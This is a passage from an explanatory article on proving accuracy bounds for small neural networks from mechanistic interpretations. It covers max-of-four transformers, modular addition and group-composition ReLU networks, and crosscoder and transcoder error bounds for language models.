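1. It goes through every combination of a largest number $m$, a last number $q$, and a count $c$ of how many of the first three places hold something smaller than $m$.
2. For each combination, it tries every smaller number $t'$, putting $t'$ in all $c$ places. It checks that $m$ still beats every wrong answer when the position terms are at their worst.
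3. If $n$ of the smaller numbers pass, the network is right on every input that fills those places with any mixture of the $n$ numbers. There are $\binom{3}{c}\,n^c$ such inputs, and $C$ adds them to the total.

This takes about 179,000 checks, compared with 16.8 million inputs for brute force. Each check also takes little computation, because $C$ looks up most of what it needs in tables it has already calculated.

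The counting rule also shows how the proof loses accuracy. Suppose the largest number is 30, the last is 29, and two of the first three places hold smaller numbers, which gives $3 \times 30^2 = 2{,}700$ possible inputs. Suppose also that every smaller number passes except 29. Putting 29 in both places would give the input 29, 29, 30, 29, the one with an estimated margin of 1.5. $C$ then counts $3 \times 29^2 = 2{,}523$ inputs as right and leaves out the other 177, including 29, 12, 30, 29, which has an estimated margin of 5.7 and is probably right. Losses like this probably explain much of the gap between the cubic proof's average bound of 95.3% and the true accuracy of 99.92%.

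In exchange, the proof takes $2^{25}$ operations instead of $2^{47}$. Running inputs one by one for $2^{25}$ operations would cover fewer than one input in 10,000.

The proof needs little of the interpretation. Gross told Filan that the only insight required is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token, and that everything else can be treated as error. The cubic proof never uses the fact that attention rises with the size of the number. $C$ reads the scores in $A$ directly, so it would work just as well if the network ranked the numbers irregularly, as long as the largest still got most of the attention.

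The proof is called cubic because the work grows with the cube of the number of tokens, so a longer input adds only a little work, unlike with brute force. Gross and colleagues also trained networks on longer inputs and applied the same strategy to them. The average accuracy bounds were 94.1% for the largest of 5 numbers, 91.4% for 10 and 88.4% for 20, and each calculation took less than two minutes. For 20 numbers, $C$ needs about $2^{29}$ operations, compared with $2^{148}$ for brute force. These results are the method's clearest success, because no other proof of high accuracy is feasible for those networks.

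### Below cubic

A shorter proof cannot check every combination of the largest number, the last number and one other. Gross and colleagues devised 100 sub-cubic strategies that use the same algorithm but bound its parts differently.

These strategies do use the fact that attention rises with size. If the largest number is far enough above the others, it hardly matters what the others are. In the network studied most closely, a smaller number would typically favour some wrong answer by up to 43 if it had all the attention. Its lower share of attention reduces this to about 13 if it is one less than the largest number, about 1.1 if it is three less, and about 0.3 if it is four less.

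$C$ can therefore treat all numbers at least $g$ below the largest as a single worst case. It counts an input as wrong if any number is below the largest by less than $g$, which leaves out about 6.9% of inputs. The required gap depends on the case and is usually between 1 and 5. Calculating the gaps in the obvious way takes longer than the brute-force proof, but this doesn't count towards the proof's length, which measures only the time needed to check it. $C$ receives the gaps in a table and only has to check that they work.

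$C$ also has to find the worst case of each part of the network separately, which can make its lower bound on the margin much too low. Suppose one part contributes about +10 to the margin when the largest number is 40 and about −10 when it is 41, while another part does the opposite. Their sum is about 0 in both cases, but the separate worst cases add up to about −20, because one occurs at 41 and the other at 40.

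The "mean+diff trick" reduces this waste. Let $f(x,y)$ and $g(y,z)$ be two contributions that share the variable $y$, and let $\bar f(y)$ be the average of $f$ over $x$. Then

$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y) + g(y,z)] \;\ge\; \min_{y,z}\,[\bar f(y) + g(y,z)] + \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y) - \bar f(y)].$$

The average is added to $g$ before $C$ computes the worst case, so the +10 and −10 cancel. Only the departures from the average need a separate worst case. This helps when $f$ varies much more with $y$ than with $x$, and the interpretation shows where this happens. In the basic sub-cubic proof, the trick raises the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2% and keeps the proof about the same length.

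Other strategies avoid calculating all of table $A$. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, splits a table into a sum of simple pieces, each with entries of the form $u_q w_t$. In $A$, the largest piece is about 620 times the size of the next. Its $u_q$ is almost the same whatever the last number $q$ is, and its $w_t$ rises steadily with $t$. These two facts are the interpretation of $A$ in algebraic form. $C$ can describe this piece with 128 values instead of 4,096, but it then has to bound the rest of $A$ without calculating it. Some strategies treat the direct path $D$ in a similar way.

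The table gives average bounds over the 151 networks, from the December 2024 revision of Gross and colleagues.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank attention | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Low-rank direct path | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% |
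| Low-rank attention and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| Quadratic attention | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

"Low-rank" strategies use the simple pieces just described. "Quadratic" strategies also bound the leftovers, using the method that takes the least computation and avoids multiplying the matrices together. They lose much of the accuracy because worst-case errors in the separate matrices compound.

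For networks this small, the strategies below the basic sub-cubic proof in the table take about as many operations as that proof and guarantee less. Their advantage is that parts of the computation grow more slowly as the network gets bigger. This advantage is limited because they all still calculate the copying table $V$ in full. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound it with little computation.

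Some choices give bounds that are true but useless, which researchers call vacuous. For example, using only singular value decomposition to bound the direct path gives an average bound of 0.0003%, or about 57 of 16.8 million inputs.

### Measuring how much a proof leaves unexplained

To compare the strategies, Gross and colleagues define a proof's unexplained dimensionality as the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct.

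The brute-force proof treats the network as an arbitrary list of 64 logits for each of $64^4$ inputs, which is $2^{30}$ values. The cubic proof uses the division into five tables, three with 4,096 entries each and two with 256 each, for a total of 12,800, or roughly $2^{14}$. The low-rank attention strategy reduces this to about $2^{12}$.

The measure counts the values that the proof has to deal with case by case. It can't be the size of the smallest description of the network, because the network has only 8,320 weights, fewer than the 12,800 values for the cubic proof. Gross made the related point to Filan that a compact proof compresses the computation of running the network on every input, not the network itself.

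Across the strategies, shorter proofs leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that short proofs require understanding. The evidence seems rather weak, because a program that works through fewer values nearly always takes fewer steps, whether or not anyone understands the network.

Comparisons between proofs of the same length are more convincing. In these comparisons, a more accurate description of the network gave a stronger proof. The mean+diff trick uses a fact about how the parts of the network vary to double the bound without making the proof noticeably longer. Strategies that replace $A$ with its largest piece also get better bounds for networks where that piece is more dominant. In the strategy with the clearest trend, this dominance accounts for 41% of the variation in the bound.

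### How close is this to interactive theorem proving?

Gross and colleagues describe their approach as "more akin to interactive theorem proving" than to the automatic methods that others use on networks. The work was divided in a similar way, with people studying the network, choosing the cases and proving the lemmas, and a computer doing the large calculation. The result covers every possible input, unlike most results from automatic solvers. An automatic solver given only the architecture would have had no basis for grouping inputs by their largest number.

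But no proof assistant has checked $Q$. Gross told Filan that $C$ is a PyTorch program and that $Q$ is "on pen and paper", although a proof assistant could handle it. Gross is a Rocq developer, so a lack of expertise was presumably not the reason. For the cubic proof, the paper gives an argument several pages long that a careful reader can follow. For the sub-cubic strategies, it gives only a one-sentence proof sketch of the theorem that $C$ never overstates the accuracy. Nor has anyone proved that the PyTorch code behaves as described in $Q$. By the standards of seL4 or CompCert, these are ordinary mathematical proofs with a computer calculation attached, and a mistake in either part could go unnoticed.

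Rounding is another gap. If it could change the result of $C$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and the network's accuracy by at most $\varepsilon'$, the guarantee for the network as it actually runs would be

$$\text{accuracy} \ge b - \varepsilon - \varepsilon'.$$

Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can calculate $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$. Both are probably tiny, since rounding can change an answer only when two logits are almost equal, but a machine-checked proof would need a number for each instead of this assumption.

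Closing these gaps would also make the length of the proof matter more. Brute force for four numbers takes about a minute in PyTorch, so there is little practical need for a shorter proof. But calculations inside a proof assistant are much slower. With a slowdown like the 80,000-fold one in TorchLean, brute force would take about two months, while the cubic proof, which needs roughly four million times fewer operations, should remain practical.

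The proofs also establish less about the algorithm than the paper suggests. Gross and colleagues write that they "formally prove that a transformer implements an algorithm", but their theorems only bound accuracy. The algorithm guided the design of $C$ but does not appear in the statement that $C$ and $Q$ prove. A network that found the largest number in some other way could satisfy the same theorem. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that the proofs produced no qualitatively new insights into the networks, so the proofs measured how complete their existing understanding was.

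The setting was about as favourable as possible, because the task has an exact specification and the whole network, without ReLU layers, reduces to five tables that a person can read. ML Anthology lists related case studies by Gross and co-authors, including one on networks with ReLU layers, which can't be reduced this way.

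## Does the method work on networks with nonlinear layers?

Most networks have ReLU or similar layers, unlike the four-number networks that Gross and colleagues studied. Gross co-wrote two later studies of small networks with such layers, and the method partly worked. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) bounded the error in an explanation of a single ReLU layer, but not the accuracy of the whole network. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of whole networks. These bounds were close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest.

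### Why ReLU gets in the way

Without ReLU, the combined effect of two inputs is the sum of their separate effects, so one table with a row for each number describes everything. ReLU breaks this rule, since ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3 but ReLU(3 − 2) is 1. With ReLU, a table would need a row for every pair of inputs, and filling it in amounts to brute force.

Depth makes this worse. Ten matrices with no ReLU between them can be multiplied into one, but with a ReLU between each pair, a description has to keep all ten. Gross told Filan that the nonlinear parts of a network seem to be the hardest to compress.

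### Adding numbers on a circle

Yip and colleagues studied networks that add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59, so that 40 and 30 give 11. Each network has an attention layer that always gives the two numbers equal weight, followed by a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The trained networks answer all 3,481 possible inputs correctly.

By 2023, other researchers had worked out the main steps, which they named the "pizza" algorithm:

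1. The network places each number on a circle, with $a$ at the angle $ka$. Here $k = 2\pi f/59$, and $f$ is a whole number called the frequency.
2. Attention averages the two points. Their midpoint lies in the direction $k(a+b)/2$.
3. The ReLU layer doubles this angle to $k(a+b)$.
4. The network scores each possible answer $c$ by how well its own angle, $kc$, matches.

For example, points at 20° and 80° have a midpoint in the direction of 50°, and doubling that angle gives 100°, the sum of the two angles.

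The earlier researchers had checked step 3 by running every input. They knew that the layer doubled the angle but not how, so their interpretation of that layer was no shorter than brute force.

### One rectangle per neuron

Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron has one main frequency, $k$, and its own angle, $\phi_i$. Apart from a factor shared by all neurons of that frequency, the neuron computes $\text{ReLU}[\cos(k(a+b)/2 + \phi_i)]$. For each answer $c$, it multiplies this value by a weight proportional to $\cos(kc + 2\phi_i)$ and adds the result to the logit of $c$. The angle in the output weights is almost exactly twice that in the input weights, and the neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

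This is how one would estimate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. The value of the curve at $\phi_i$ is its height, and the size of the neuron's weights determines its width. The exact area is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

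To see why, let $\theta = k(a+b)/2 + \phi$. The integral covers a full turn, so it doesn't matter where it starts. The second cosine becomes $\cos(2\theta - k(a+b-c))$, which splits into a $\cos 2\theta$ part and a $\sin 2\theta$ part. The sine part cancels, because ReLU$[\cos\theta]$ is the same for $\theta$ and $-\theta$. What remains is

$$\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\,\cos 2\theta\,d\theta,$$

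and this last integral is 2/3.

The result is largest when $c$ is the right answer, because the cosine is then 1. But a single frequency separates the answers poorly. At frequency 12, an answer that is 5 too high scores 0.994, almost the same as the right answer, which scores 1. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely also uses frequencies 18, 21 and 22. If all four frequencies count equally, the right answer scores a total of 4, and the answer that is 5 too high scores only about 0.85.

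The estimate is fairly accurate even with few rectangles. When $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero, the exact area is 0.667. The estimate is 0.785 with eight evenly spaced neurons and 0.693 with sixteen.

### Bounding the error without trying every input

To turn this explanation into a guarantee, Yip and colleagues needed to bound the difference between the rectangles and the exact area. They first split ReLU into two parts, $\text{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$. The $x/2$ part is linear, so a table can describe it, and its integral is zero. The remaining part, apart from a factor of ½, gives the curve

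$$h(\phi) = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right|\cos(kc + 2\phi).$$

Its slope is never steeper than 2, whatever $a$, $b$ and $c$ are. At a distance $d$ from $\phi_i$, the curve therefore differs from the top of the rectangle by at most $2d$. If rectangle $i$ has width $w_i$, adding up these differences gives

$$\left|\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} h(\phi)\,d\phi - \sum_i w_i\,h(\phi_i)\right| \;\le\; \sum_i \int_{\text{rectangle } i} 2\,|\phi - \phi_i|\,d\phi.$$

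A rectangle centred on its $\phi_i$ adds $w_i^2/2$ to the bound, and an off-centre one adds more. A second term accounts for the small difference between each neuron's output angle and twice its input angle.

The right-hand side contains no $a$, $b$ or $c$, so one calculation covers all 205,379 combinations of the three. This calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons.

The table gives the results for the network studied most closely, as fractions of the integral's average size. A bound of 1 would be no better than estimating the integral as zero.

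| Frequency | True error, by brute force | Guaranteed bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are 10 to 16 times the true errors. Overestimates partly cancel neighboring underestimates, but Yip and colleagues found no efficient way to calculate how much. The results also depend on splitting ReLU in two. For the whole function, the absolute error bound at frequency 12 is 0.55, which is vacuous because the integral's average size is 0.42. The bounds for the other three frequencies are between 0.34 and 0.40, slightly below that average.

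The explanation holds for most, but not all, of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the explanation requires. These networks used 358 frequencies between them. For 295 of these frequencies, the true errors were below 0.1, and the median bound was 47% of what estimating the integral as zero would give.

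None of this proves that a network adds correctly, because the bounds cover the integration error but leave out several smaller contributions to the logits, including the layer's biases and the path that bypasses the ReLU layer. Yip and colleagues describe how a complete proof might handle these, but they did not write one.

Unlike the four-number proofs, though, this study did reveal something new about the networks. The pizza algorithm has a weakness: when the two points are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the signal almost vanishes. For a single frequency, the logit should be

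$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where the first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Strangely, the actual logits fit the formula better without this factor (98% of the variation explained, compared with 86%). Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker signal at twice the main frequency, which most neurons also carry. It adds a term proportional to $-\cos(k(a-b))\cos(k(a+b-c))$. When the points are nearly opposite, $\cos(k(a-b))$ is close to −1, so the extra term supports the right answer just when the main signal is weakest.

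### Networks that combine shuffles

Wu and colleagues studied a broader kind of task. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the ways of shuffling some cards. The order can matter. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives BCA, but the reverse order gives CAB.

The group $S_5$ consists of the 120 ways of shuffling five objects. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with a single layer of 128 ReLU neurons, to take two shuffles $x$ and $y$ and output their combination, $xy$. There are 14,400 possible inputs.

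Their explanation of these networks is easiest to follow for three objects, represented by the corners A, B and C of an equilateral triangle. Each of the six ways of shuffling the labels matches a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can carry out. If $\rho(g)$ is the matrix for the shuffle $g$, mathematicians call $\rho$ a representation of the group of shuffles, and Wu and colleagues call the set of corners a $\rho$-set. For $S_5$, the main figure has five corners and is four-dimensional.

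Each neuron deals with one pair of corners, $b$ and $b'$. Together, the neurons for all the pairs give the answer $z$ a logit of

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} \big(b \cdot \rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\big)\;\text{ReLU}\big[\mathbf{a}\cdot(b - b')\big],$$

where $x^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $x$, and $\mathbf{a}$ is a fixed vector that all the neurons share. If $z$ is the right answer, then $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ is the shuffle that changes nothing.

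Suppose the dot products of $\mathbf{a}$ with corners A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1. The ReLU is then positive for only three pairs: 1 for (A, B), 1 for (B, C) and 2 for (A, C). The dot product of two different corners is −½, and the sum has a minus sign in front, so the right answer gets a logit of ½ × (1 + 1 + 2) = 2. A wrong answer moves some corner onto another one. The dot product of a corner with itself is 1, which the minus sign turns into a penalty.

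| Effect of $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ on the triangle | Logit of $z$ |
|---|---|
| None ($z$ is the right answer) | 2 |
| Swaps A and B | 0.5 |
| Swaps B and C | 0.5 |
| Swaps A and C | −1 |
| Rotates the triangle, in either direction | −1 |

The right answer's logit is 1.5 higher than any other. The formula depends on $x$, $y$ and $z$ only through $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, so all 36 possible inputs produce the same six logits, assigned to different answers. Running this idealized network on one input is therefore enough to show that it is right on all 36. For $S_5$, one input is likewise enough to cover all 14,400.

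### A verifier that doesn't trust the interpretation

Trained networks follow this formula only approximately. To find out how much that matters, Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier $V$, a program that takes the weights $\theta$, the group $G$ and an interpretation $\pi$. The interpretation is a list of labels that assigns each neuron a representation, a pair of corners and a vector $\mathbf{a}$. Like the computation $C$ in the four-number proofs, the verifier must never overstate the accuracy, and this has to hold whatever interpretation it receives:

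$$V(\theta, G, \pi) \le \text{accuracy of the network} \qquad \text{for every } \pi, \text{ true or false.}$$

Without this requirement, the interpretation could simply state that the accuracy is 100%, and a verifier that believed it would return a false bound.

The requirement also makes it safe to find interpretations with unreliable methods. Wu and colleagues used a program to label the neurons, but the step that clusters vectors was fragile, so they ran the program several times on each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound. Even wrong labels cannot produce a bound above the true accuracy, so choosing the best run is legitimate here, though it would invalidate an ordinary statistical test.

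The verifier works as follows.

1. It checks that the labels are consistent, for example that the corners really do form a $\rho$-set and that $\mathbf{a}$ is the same for every neuron in it.
2. It builds an idealized network from the labels, which follows the formula exactly.
3. It runs the idealized network on one input to find the margin $M$ by which the right answer beats every other answer.
4. For each input, it bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the idealized ones. Let $D_1$ be the most by which the right answer's logit can be lower in the real network, and $D_2$ the most by which any wrong answer's can be higher.
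5. It counts the inputs for which $M > D_1 + D_2$. The real network must be right on these, because its own margin is at least $M - D_1 - D_2$.

The triangle's margin is 1.5, so if each of these differences were 0.5, the real network would still give the right answer, with a lead of at least 0.5.

Step 4 relies on the fact that changing a ReLU's input by some amount never changes its output by more than that amount. Small differences in the input weights therefore cause only small differences in the neurons' values, and the verifier can use the overall size of the output weights to bound how much these differences affect the logits.

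The verifier still goes through all 14,400 inputs at this step, whereas the cubic proof for the four-number networks avoided listing inputs. It calculates the neurons' values for each input but saves time by skipping most of the 120 logits. In theory, the speedup grows with the size of the group, and for $S_5$ the measured speedup was about threefold. Wu and colleagues also give a shorter calculation that doesn't go through the inputs, but its bound is looser.

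### Results for the 100 networks

| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| New explanation, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| New explanation, the 55% of networks that fit it | 91.7% | – |
| Earlier explanation, based on cosets | 0% | – |

The average guarantee was 50.4%, but hardly any individual network was close to that. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Nearly all of the average comes from the 55 networks that fit the explanation, which had an average guarantee of 91.7% (55% of 91.7% is 50.4%).

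When Wu and colleagues inspected the other 45 networks, they found that networks departed from the explanation in two ways. In some, the vector $\mathbf{a}$ varied between neurons, so the logits did not depend only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$. These networks also tended to have larger weights and a higher training error, which is independent evidence that they work differently. Other networks had no neurons for some pairs of corners. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks estimate the full sum from a sample of its terms, much as the addition networks estimate an integral.

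Missing pairs were more common for groups whose figures have many corners relative to the size of the group. The explanation did not fit 78% of the networks for $A_5$, the 60 shuffles of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps. It did not fit 48% of the networks for $S_4$, the shuffles of four objects.

### Testing rival explanations

Two earlier papers gave conflicting accounts of how networks perform this task. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks multiply the matrices of a representation, but they didn't explain how the ReLUs do this. In 2024, Stander and colleagues proposed that the networks use cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that divide up a group. For example, the 24 shuffles in $S_5$ that move the first object to the second place form a coset. In their account, a neuron's two inputs cancel when the answer is in a particular coset, and otherwise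 the neuron raises the logits of answers outside that coset.

The coset explanation doesn't specify how large a neuron's value is when its inputs don't cancel, or exactly what the neuron's output weights are. A verifier based on it has to use the worst case for both, and it guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. The explanation also leaves out a bias term, so Wu and colleagues trained networks without one to give it a better chance, but the bounds were still vacuous.

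Stander and colleagues had supported their account with experiments in which they altered a network and measured the effect. For instance, swapping the weights for the two inputs ruined the accuracy, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value improved performance. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on networks that add numbers modulo 53 and found effects in the same directions. Because 53 is prime, the group of numbers modulo 53 has no cosets of the kind the explanation needs, so the experiments could not have distinguished between the two methods.

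This is a good case for using proofs to test explanations, at least when the proofs succeed, because it is hard to get a guarantee of nearly 100% from an explanation that misses something important. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations found by any other method. The bounds also revealed differences that existing tests missed. All 100 networks have the properties that both earlier groups described, but 45 of them don't fit the new explanation.

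A failed proof is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues grant that a vacuous bound is not strong evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal account into a verifier involves choices, and some of theirs may have been too pessimistic. They were also testing a rival to their own explanation, and a supporter of the coset account might have written a better verifier for it. They think the coset account is partly right. They show that a neuron's input weights have the structure they found exactly when the neuron uses a single representation and is constant on cosets, which are the properties the two earlier groups described.

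The new explanation also accounts for why networks learn one of $S_5$'s two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, which the bounds don't measure. The more common one needs only 5 corners, or 25 neurons for all the pairs, while the rarer one needs 10 corners and 100 neurons.

### Later work on the same tasks

Research in 2026 added theorems about why networks learn this kind of structure. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, for any finite group, an idealized version of gradient descent drives each neuron towards a single representation. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two earlier explanations and connects $\rho$-sets to its own analysis. That analysis covers longer sequences and replaces ReLU with polynomials. These results make it less surprising that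 different networks learn similar methods, but they don't bound the accuracy of any particular network.

Other theorems concern networks whose weights come from a formula. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network for modular addition, with cosine weights and random angles, gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for several such designs, but with 16 neurons its ReLU versions are right only 4% to 7% of the time. A theorem about ever-wider networks therefore needs an error bound like the one from Yip and colleagues before it applies to a network with 512 neurons. Small networks with deliberately chosen weights can be easier to verify. *Spec2Weights* (2026) certifies 12 of 15 networks whose weights a language model wrote directly.

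*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) offers a rival account of modular addition. It argues that "pizza" networks and the supposedly different "clock" networks both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an ancient method for identifying a number from its remainders. Gross suggested to Filan that researchers could compare such accounts by giving each the same amount of detail and seeing which leads to the better bound. The comparison would be fairer if the supporters of each account wrote their own verifier.

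However, Yip and colleagues call their approach "highly labour intensive", and both studies relied on mathematics that already described the task well. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to applying the method to larger networks is that someone must write a proof by hand for each model and task.

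## Does the method reach language models?

Nobody has yet turned an interpretation of a language model into a useful bound on the whole model's performance. Writing a proof by hand for every model and task is impractical, so researchers have tried generating the bound automatically from an interpretation in a standard form. They have also tried proving smaller claims, such as that an interpretation stays accurate when the input changes slightly.

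The smaller results are easy to mistake for bigger ones, because three claims sound much alike:

- the interpretation matches the network on every input;
- the interpretation matches the network near particular inputs;
- the network behaves well on every input.

A network can give terrible answers even if an interpretation matches it perfectly. An interpretation that matches the network on inputs close to one sentence may not match it on another sentence.

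### Stand-ins for layers that people can't read

A language model has layers of neurons, called MLP layers, between its attention layers. They are like the ReLU layer in the addition networks. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a stand-in network that describes the model's activations using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model then labels each feature by reading the text that activates it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of weights.

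The simplest stand-in is a sparse autoencoder. If $h$ is the list of activations at one point in the model, it computes

$$u = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,u + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\phi$ sets most of the features in $u$ to zero, and training brings the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$. Two other stand-ins have much the same design but reproduce different things.

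| Stand-in | What it reads | What it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one point | The same activations |
| Transcoder | The input to an MLP layer | The output of that layer |
| Crosscoder | Activations at many points | All of those activations, from one shared list of features |

Sensible labels are not good evidence that a stand-in matches the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites a finding that sparse autoencoders score about as well on automatic tests of their labels when the model has random weights as when it is trained.

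### From a crosscoder to a bound

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, which Gross co-wrote, describes a procedure that would turn any crosscoder into a proof.

Let $a^l$ be the model's real activations after layer $l$, and let $f^l$ be the function that the layer computes, so that $a^l = f^l(a^{l-1})$. For a given input, the crosscoder supplies one list of feature strengths, $u$, and a matrix $D^l$ that converts this list into approximate activations at each layer. The aim is to bound the error $\lVert a^l - D^l u \rVert$ at the last layer. Going through the point $f^l(D^{l-1}u)$ splits the error in two:

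$$\lVert a^l - D^l u \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f^l(a^{l-1}) - f^l(D^{l-1}u) \rVert + \lVert f^l(D^{l-1}u) - D^l u \rVert.$$

The first part is the error inherited from the previous layer. Suppose that moving the input of $f^l$ by some distance never moves its output by more than $K^l$ times that distance. ($K^l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant.) If the previous error was at most $\varepsilon^{l-1}$, the error after layer $l$ is at most

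$$\varepsilon^l = K^l\,\varepsilon^{l-1} + \underbrace{\lVert f^l(D^{l-1}u) - D^l u \rVert}_{\text{feature-transition error}}.$$

The feature-transition error is the new error that layer $l$ adds. Applying the formula layer by layer gives $\varepsilon^N$ for the final layer, and the model's loss is at most $\varepsilon^N$ plus the distance between $D^N u$ and the right output. This works because the layers share one list of features. With a separate autoencoder at each layer, the proof would also have to show how each list of features turns into the next.

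The errors compound quickly. If $K^l$ is 2 and every layer adds a new error of 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 1.5 after four and over 100 after ten.

To bound the new error without running the layer, the procedure treats each feature as if it acted alone. Let $g_v(u_v)$ be the typical effect of feature $v$ on the layer's output when its strength is $u_v$. This depends on a single number, so a program can work it out in advance. Then

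$$\lVert f^l(D^{l-1}u) - D^l u \rVert \;\le\; \underbrace{\Big\lVert f^l(D^{l-1}u) - \sum_v g_v(u_v) \Big\rVert}_{\text{interaction}} + \Big\lVert \sum_v g_v(u_v) - D^l u \Big\rVert.$$

The interaction term measures how much the layer's response to all the features together differs from the sum of its responses to each feature separately. For a purely linear layer, this difference could be zero, but with ReLU it usually isn't.

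In an MLP layer, the procedure keeps only the dominant feature at each neuron, the one that contributes most, and counts the others as error. Suppose three features contribute 3, −1 and 0.5 to a neuron. The neuron outputs ReLU(2.5) = 2.5. The dominant feature alone would give 3, so the true error is 0.5. The bound adds the sizes of the other two contributions without letting them cancel, which gives 1.5, and then multiplies this by the size of the neuron's output weights.

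### How good is the crosscoder bound?

The main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. Its crosscoder has 1,536 features and covers 17 points in the model. The dominant feature supplies only 30% of an average neuron's input, measured by contribution size, so most of the input would count as error.

Training with a penalty on interactions raises the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, or to 92% if the reconstruction error is allowed to grow by a quarter. With a moderate penalty, using only the dominant feature at each neuron in the second MLP layer retains 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without a penalty. The trade-off looks similar in the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and a billion weights.

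This improves the bound, but not nearly enough. According to the paper, the bounds are non-vacuous within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. The reconstructions also get worse with depth. Even with all of its features, the crosscoder recovers over 90% of the first MLP layer's contribution to performance but only 13% of the last one's. The proof is also incomplete, because nobody has worked out the interaction terms for attention or for layer normalization, which rescales the activations. Attention looks promising, since only a few pairs of features seem to interact strongly.

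It is also unclear whether the proof would be compact. The procedure checks each input in a dataset separately and picks the dominant features for each one, so it saves computation only if these checks take less than running the model. The resulting bound covers performance on that dataset, not on new text. Grouping similar inputs might help, as it did in the cubic proof for the four-number networks, but no one has tried this with a crosscoder.

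Some networks may not suit the single-feature approximation. In a network for modular addition, each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine signal, and the reconstruction breaks down once one feature supplies more than about 60% of a neuron's input.

### Bounding the gap between a layer and its stand-in

Ladner and Althoff set aside the model's performance and ask only how far a stand-in can be from the layer it describes. They call a transcoder $\delta$-equivalent to an MLP layer on a region $B$ if

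$$\big|\,\text{MLP}(h)_i - \text{TC}(h)_i\,\big| \le \delta \qquad \text{for every } h \text{ in } B \text{ and every output } i.$$

For a sparse autoencoder, the comparison is between $h$ and its reconstruction. How small $\delta$ must be depends on the scale of the activations and on what the interpretation is for, and the definition does not specify it.

Ladner and Althoff build the region from paraphrases of a sentence. They replace words with synonyms or have a language model rephrase the sentence, then run every version through the model. They record the activations at one chosen word, and the region is the smallest box that contains all of them.

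A solver then has to bound the difference over the box. Bounding the layer and the stand-in separately would waste a lot of information. Suppose that, for inputs between 0 and 1, the layer computes $2x$ and the stand-in computes $1.9x + 0.05$. Their outputs range from 0 to 2 and from 0.05 to 1.95, so the separate ranges allow a difference of up to 1.95. Subtracting the formulas first gives $0.1x - 0.05$, which is never more than 0.05 from zero. Ladner and Althoff join the layer and its stand-in into one network that outputs the difference, so that the solver can cancel whatever they share.

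The result is an upper bound on the true gap. A search for bad inputs gives a lower bound, and the difference between the two shows how much a loose calculation might have inflated the upper bound. The median check takes about 1.4 minutes on a laptop, and Lean has checked the extra steps that make it this fast.

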